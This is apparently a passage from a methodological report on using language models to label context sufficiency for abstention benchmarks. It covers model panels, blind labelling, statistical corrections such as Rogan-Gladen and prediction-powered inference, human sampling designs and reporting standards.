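Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. On a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often went to a wrong answer.

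A panel of labelling models can fail in the same way. Suppose three models each have a 60% chance of calling a guessable question's insufficient context sufficient:

| Rule for the label "sufficient" | Errors independent | All three make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 60% | 60% |
| Two of three agree | 64.8% | 60% |
| All three agree | 21.6% | 60% |

A majority vote slightly raises the error rate here, because each model is wrong more often than right. Requiring all three to agree helps a lot if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the models learned the same facts in training. Three "sufficient" labels on the *Home Alone* passage would be little better than one, because all three models probably learned where Columbus was born.

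Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because at least one model must be wrong. An evaluator can provisionally accept unanimous labels and send the rest to a person. But a person also needs to check a sample of the unanimous labels, because some will be guesses that the models share.

Labels from a small model that knows less could be just as bad as those from a larger one. Zhang and colleagues found that leakage grew with size in most model families, but a model can answer without knowing anything relevant. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 84.3% of the insufficient cases when it reasoned first. An evaluator who switched to a small model would replace correct guesses with wrong ones.

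### Hiding the tested answers

Evaluators can prevent a tested model's responses from influencing the labels by assigning and saving all the labels before running the tested models. The labelling model sees only the question and the context, in a session without earlier conversations or scores. This takes almost no extra effort, and it would have removed one of the main doubts about the MexRegQA audit.

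Human reviewers also need to work out their answers before seeing anyone else's. Moharir and colleagues had three annotators answer each of 200 questions without seeing the benchmark's answer or one another's. The majority answer matched the benchmark's on 173 questions. For the other 27, two new reviewers worked out the answer from the same evidence before seeing the benchmark's, and a third settled any disagreement. The reviewers found no wrong benchmark answers but judged seven of the questions ambiguous.

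However, the annotators saw only the entries that the benchmark listed as evidence, with the links between them. They did not have to find the evidence in a file of up to 100,000 tokens, and they could not discover a contradiction elsewhere in it. Hiding the answer therefore protected their judgement only about the listed entries.

Tested models sometimes find a fact that the labelling model overlooked, and a strict rule against looking at their answers would waste this information. Evaluators could save the first labels and then use the tested models' answers to review disputed ones. To avoid favouring the model whose answers they examine most closely, they would need to review cases in the same way for every tested model, including some where no model's answer conflicted with the label. They would also need to publish both the original and the revised labels.

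Hiding the answers does nothing about guesses that the labelling model makes on its own.

### Matching designs to routes

| Design | What it prevents | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book filter | Recall and some lucky guesses, for the models in the filter | Guesses that need part of the context; knowledge of newer models | Loses well-known subjects |
| Invented, private or recent facts | Recall | Short lists of options; assumptions about typical cases | Writing and renewing questions |
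| Paired contexts | Any guess by a labelling model, because the edit determines the label | Clues left in the shorter version | Human checking; artificial gaps |
| Exact quotations | Remembered or invented facts with no matching text | Real words that don't establish the fact | Rejects some fair inferences |
| Other families or panels | Errors peculiar to one model or family | Knowledge and assumptions that models share | Several labels per case |
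| Hidden answers | Influence from tested models' responses | Guesses the labelling model makes alone | Facts that tested models find need a separate review |

The question about Camila Cabello's native language, paired with a text from which the sentence about her language has been removed, shows how the designs work together. A closed-book filter would probably remove the question, since most models are likely to answer it correctly without the text. If the evaluator keeps it, a panel may agree that the text is sufficient, because every model can infer the answer from Havana. A quotation rule helps only if the final reviewer rejects "born in Havana, Cuba" as proof of a native language. Hiding Llama's answer from the labelling model also hides Llama's argument about Cuba, but the labelling model could easily produce the same argument itself.

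An invented name stops a model from using what it remembers about the singer, but Havana is still a clue to the singer's language. The evaluator therefore also has to replace the birthplace and the description "Cuban-American", for example with a fictional town in a fictional country. The evaluator then prepares two versions of the text, only one of which states the singer's language. Once a person has checked both versions, the evaluator can be confident of their labels.

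The invented pair tests whether a labelling model detects a missing fact, but not how it labels a question about a famous singer whose language it can already name. To measure that, the evaluator has to keep the real question and have people label it.

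## Using human labels to correct the scores

A test built on real questions and real search results usually has too many contexts for people to label them all. But people can label a sample, and an evaluator can use the labelling model's errors in that sample to correct results based on thousands of the model's other labels.

### Correcting the share of answerable questions

The simplest result to correct is the share of questions in a test that are answerable. The calculation uses the false-sufficient rate, f, and the true-sufficient rate, t, which is the share of truly sufficient cases that the model labels sufficient. If the true share of sufficient cases is θ, the model will on average report the share

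p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term is the correct "sufficient" labels and the second is the false ones. Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ(t − f), so

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

The true share is the observed share minus the false-sufficient rate, all divided by the difference between the true-sufficient rate and the false-sufficient rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade responses. The correction works the same way for sufficiency labels.

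In the study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 44.6% of 500 MuSiQue questions sufficient. Its rates in the 115-case test were t = 93.5% and f = 7.5%, which gives

θ = (0.446 − 0.075) / (0.935 − 0.075) ≈ 43.1%

The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With these error rates, the raw share would be exactly right if 54% of the contexts were sufficient. It would be too high if fewer were sufficient and too low if more were.

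The estimate is less certain than the small correction suggests. Its approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of cases that only the model labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of insufficient and sufficient cases that people labelled. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval for MuSiQue is about 34% to 51%. More than half of the variance comes from the 115 human labels. If Gemini labelled an unlimited number of MuSiQue questions, the margin would shrink only from about 8 points to 6.

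Even this interval is too narrow if Gemini makes errors at a different rate on MuSiQue. None of the 115 cases came from that benchmark, whose insufficient cases may be easier or harder to guess. If the rate on MuSiQue were 20%, close to GPT-4o's 21.9% on FaithEval, the estimate would be

θ = (0.446 − 0.20) / (0.935 − 0.20) ≈ 33.4%

This is just outside the interval, because the interval allows for chance in the 115 cases but not for a change of dataset.

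Results from von Däniken and colleagues show how much error borrowed rates can introduce. In one of their HotpotQA experiments, GPT-4o-mini labelled 26% of the contexts sufficient, but only 15% contained every document on the benchmark's list. Measured against that list, t was 77% and f was 17%. With these rates the formula must return 15%, because they come from the same questions. With the rates from the 115-case test, it returns 21%. Those rates were measured on a different labelling model, so this is a harsher test than applying one model's rates to a new dataset, but evaluators may be tempted to borrow published rates in this way.

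The formula can still be accurate when the human-labelled data and the test have different shares of positives. Lee and colleagues simulated a test in which half of the cases were positive, and varied the share of positives in the human-labelled data from 25% to 75%. The formula stayed accurate throughout because t and f did not change. An evaluator can therefore measure t and f on a set with unusually many insufficient contexts, as long as those contexts are as easy to guess, and as hard to read, as the ones in the test.

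### Why the right share can leave the scores wrong

An evaluator can recover the correct share of answerable questions and still misjudge the tested models. In the invented example of models A and B, the labelling model's false-sufficient rate is 27% overall, but 60% on guessable questions and 5% on the others. It reports that 63.5% of the questions are answerable, and the formula correctly reduces this to 50%. Applying the same 27% to the models' scores gives a much worse result for A:

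| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 69.0% | 92.5% |
| Score under the model's labels | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| Corrected with one false-sufficient rate | 84.4% | 92.9% |
| Corrected separately for guessable and other questions | 69.0% | 92.5% |

Correcting with the single rate moves A further from its true score. A abstained on 228 of the cases labelled insufficient. The correction assumes that the labelling model labels 27% of insufficient cases as sufficient, so it treats these 228 as 73% of A's appropriate abstentions and estimates the total as 228 / 0.73 = 312. But A abstained only 240 times in the whole test. The labelling model mislabelled only 5% of A's abstentions, because most of the false labels are on guessable questions, where A never abstains. The single rate works for B because B abstains equally often on guessable and other questions.

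### Separate error rates for guessable questions

The last row of the table comes from estimating the error rates by group:

1. The labelling model answers every question several times without the context. The evaluator uses a threshold fixed in advance to divide the questions into guessable and other.
2. People label a random sample of contexts from each group.
3. The evaluator calculates t and f for each group and corrects each tested model's results within it.
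4. The evaluator adds up the groups.

For A, dividing 228 by 0.95 instead of 0.73 gives the right number, 240. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for other features that may affect a judge, such as response length.

The correction works perfectly in the example because, within each group, the labelling errors are unrelated to A's behaviour. Real groups meet this condition less well, because a closed-book test misses some guessable questions and the ones it finds vary in how easy they are to guess. Any remaining link between the errors and A's behaviour within a group will still distort the scores.

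Small groups also make the correction unstable. If people judge 50 guessable cases insufficient and the labelling model labels 30 of them sufficient, the 95% margin of error on that 60% rate is about 14 points. The correction then divides by 0.4, which multiplies chance errors in the counts by 2.5. If the false-sufficient rate is near 100%, the model's labels contain almost no information about that group, and people would have to label its cases.

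### Correcting the score directly

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the need to know why the labels are wrong. The evaluator scores each tested model on a random sample of cases twice, once with the model-assigned labels and once with human labels, and adds the average difference to the score from the large set:

corrected score = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

Here s̃ is the tested model's score on a case (1 or 0) under the model-assigned label, and s is its score under the human label. The first sum covers the N cases that only the labelling model has labelled, and the second covers the n cases with both labels.

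Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example have only model-assigned labels, and people label another 200 drawn at random from the same source. When human labels replace the model's on those 200, A loses a point on 22 responses, mostly because it guessed where it should have abstained, and gains a point on 2. The average change is −20/200, so A's score falls by 10 percentage points, from 78.6% to 68.6%. B loses a point on 1 response and gains a point on 26, so its score rises by 12.5 percentage points to 92.7%. Both corrected scores are close to the true scores, and the method doesn't require anyone to decide which questions were guessable.

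One set of human labels can serve every tested model that received the same contexts, but the evaluator has to calculate the difference separately for each model. Applying model A's correction to model B would make B's score less accurate. If a language model also grades the responses, people should grade the sampled responses too, because otherwise PPI corrects only the errors in the sufficiency labels.

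PPI also needs the human-labelled cases to come from the same population as the rest. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, its estimates became biased when the share of positive cases differed between the two sets. The misclassification formula can use labels from another dataset if the error rates are the same in both. PPI needs a fresh random sample, but it works regardless of how the labelling errors arise.

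### How much human labelling a model can save

These corrections still leave the evaluator dependent on people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate the greatest saving that any unbiased method of this kind can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the scores a judge would give, n human labels can do the work of at most

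n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many cases the judge scores. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model succeeds. In that situation a judge can at best halve the number of human labels required.

B is such a case, because its true score is 92.5% and the two sets of labels give it the same score on only about 87% of questions. The margins below are for 95% intervals:

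| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| PPI | ±5.3 points | ±5.4 points |
| PPI with the best weighting | ±4.9 points | ±3.2 points |

For B, ordinary PPI is less precise than ignoring the model-assigned labels altogether. The weighted version solves this by averaging PPI with the human-only estimate, giving PPI the weight

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / [(1 + n/N) Var(s̃)]

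The evaluator estimates the covariance and variance from the data. For B, the best weight is about 0.29, and the corrected estimate using 200 human labels is as precise as one using about 260 human labels alone. For A, the equivalent number is about 350.

Dorner and colleagues found similar limits on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The possible reduction in labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. A larger reduction is possible if judging is easier than the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could at best cut the labels needed by a factor of four. Labelling sufficiency may be easier than answering well and abstaining appropriately, but an evaluator has to measure whether this is true for each test.

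Their work also explains why a high agreement rate is not enough to rank models. If a judge scores a share r of cases correctly, the true scores of two models may have to differ by more than 2(1 − r) for the judge to be certain to rank them correctly. In the worst case, a labelling model with 93% accuracy could reverse the order of two models that are almost 14 points apart.

Lee and colleagues calculate when it is better to have people label test cases and ignore the model than to use the misclassification formula. If the labelling model is equally accurate on sufficient and insufficient cases, the corrected estimate can be more precise than the human labels alone only if that accuracy exceeds about 85%. At 93%, the corrected estimate is more precise whenever the true share of sufficient cases is between about 10% and 90%. With the direct-label prompt, GPT-4o exceeded 85% on only one of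 the eleven test sets in Jain and Garimella's comparison, although errors in the gold labels may have lowered some of its results.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with design-based supervised learning (DSL), another way to combine expert and model labels, on other labelling tasks, using four datasets of fairly short texts. On average, both methods came closer to the reference results than a small set of expert labels did alone. DSL did better than PPI overall, but its performance varied more across datasets.

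### Modelling the errors directly

PPI treats the labelling model as a black box. An evaluator with few human labels may get a more precise result by including the model's error rates in the calculation and restricting them to plausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this with constrained maximum likelihood in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. If applied to sufficiency labels, their method would find the values of θ, t and f that best explain both the human-labelled cases and the larger set labelled only by the model, while keeping t and f within ranges calculated from the human labels.

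By default these are 75% credible intervals, so each has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. If the human sample contained 4 false "sufficient" labels among 53 insufficient cases, as in the 115-case test, f would have to lie between about 5% and 14%. More human labels would narrow this range.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe model responses. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was up to about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, most when human labels were scarce.

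The method also introduces some bias. If the true rate lies outside the allowed range, adding more model-assigned labels won't remove the error. With labels borrowed from the 115-case test, the allowed range would exclude a false-sufficient rate of 20% on MuSiQue even if that rate were correct. When most contexts are insufficient, an error in f matters more than an equal error in t. Grouping by confidence may not separate guesses from well-founded labels, because a labelling model can be very confident about a fact it has memorised.

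The Bayesian model of von Däniken and colleagues comes closer to addressing guessability. It describes each case by whether the context is sufficient, whether the tested model abstains and whether its answer is correct. It lets the judge's error rates differ for each combination, so it can account for false "sufficient" labels being more common when the tested model answers correctly. The researchers first considered a simpler model that assumed the judge's errors did not depend on the tested model's behaviour, but preliminary analyses did not support that assumption.

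The extra flexibility requires 18 additional parameters, and a weak judge provides little information about them. The researchers started with 200 fully labelled HotpotQA cases and added 5,000 labelled only by GPT-4o-mini. The 95% credible interval for how often the tested model behaved appropriately narrowed only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points, and the average error hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini was an older model that had to give its verdict without reasoning, so a better labelling model might have helped more.

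They also studied which human labels are most useful on a limited budget. If the evaluator already knows whether the tested model abstained, a sufficiency label determines the score unless the model answered from a sufficient context. In that case, someone has to check the answer. For one tested model, Qwen3.5 9B, sufficiency labels alone provided about 66% of the information available from labelling both sufficiency and correctness, compared with 29% for correctness labels alone.

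### When a model can replace a labeller

Before relying on a labelling model, an evaluator can test whether it does at least as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 cases:

1. Set one person's labels aside.
2. For each case, compare that person's label and the model's label with the labels of the remaining people.
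3. Test statistically whether the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for each person, and adjust for having run several tests.
5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with some kind of prompt.

Many projects can't get the same people to label every case, so *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses any three or more human labels per case, whoever gave them. The test repeatedly draws random samples of cases, replaces one human label in each case with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with more than two labellers. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most a tenth, so an alpha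 of 0.70 could fall to 0.67. About 100 cases are often enough.

Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting methods for each combination. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level people's judgements have too little in common for a model to preserve.

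For an abstention test, a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both procedures are based on overall agreement, so a model could pass while making most of its errors on guessable questions. Running the test separately on those questions would help. Neither procedure can detect an error that people and models share. If all three labellers know where Chris Columbus was born and accept the *Home Alone* passage, a model that does the same will look like a good replacement.

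### Drawing the sample

The corrections are only as good as the human labels they rely on. The people who assign those labels should not see the labelling model's verdict or any tested model's response. They can guard against guessing by marking the words that establish each required fact.

The evaluator should choose cases at random within groups, such as the datasets or search systems in the test, each divided into guessable and other questions. A simple random sample may contain too few guessable cases to estimate their error rate, so the evaluator can sample them more heavily and then weight the results. Suppose a test has 200 guessable questions and 800 others, and people label 100 of each. Each labelled guessable question then represents two questions, and each of the others represents eight. Without these weights, guessable questions would make up half of the estimate instead of a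 fifth.

For a given budget, Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labels between truly insufficient and truly sufficient cases. The best ratio is roughly

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[f / (1 − t)]

With p = 44.6%, f = 20% and t = 93.5%, an evaluator with 200 labels should aim for about 137 insufficient cases and 63 sufficient ones. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which cases are insufficient, but a small pilot sample gives rough values for f and t. The evaluator can then shift the balance by drawing extra cases from those the model labelled insufficient. These cases need weights too, because the sample would otherwise underrepresent false "sufficient" labels.

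The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. If the false-sufficient rate is around 20%, measuring it to within 8 percentage points takes about 100 truly insufficient cases, and measuring it to within 5 takes about 250.

At least two people should label each case independently. If they disagree, a third can decide, but the evaluator should keep the case and all the original labels. Dropping disputed cases makes the labelling model look better than it is. For example, if it is wrong on 9 of 180 undisputed cases and 8 of 20 disputed ones, its error rate is 8.5%, but it appears to be 5% without the disputed cases. The evaluator can also recalculate the scores twice, counting every disputed case first as sufficient and then as insufficient. If the ranking of the tested models changes, the ranking depends on how the labellers judge borderline cases.

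### What to publish

Readers can judge a score based on model-assigned labels only if they know how the evaluator produced and checked them. An evaluation should publish:

- the definition of sufficiency, including how much inference and common knowledge it allows, and the instructions given to people and to the model
- the labelling model's exact version and prompt, any limit on the length of the context, and whether the model saw a reference answer or a tested model's response
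- which tested models come from the same family as the labelling model or the response judge
- how the evaluator drew the human sample, with the number of cases and the weight for each group
- how often the labellers agreed, and how the evaluator settled disagreements
- all four counts of correct and incorrect labels, separately for each dataset and for guessable and other questions
- each tested model's score before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample

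The individual labels should be public too, where privacy and copyright allow. Other researchers can then apply a stricter or looser definition to the disputed cases. They can also use the same human sample to correct a later model's score, as long as that model receives the same contexts.
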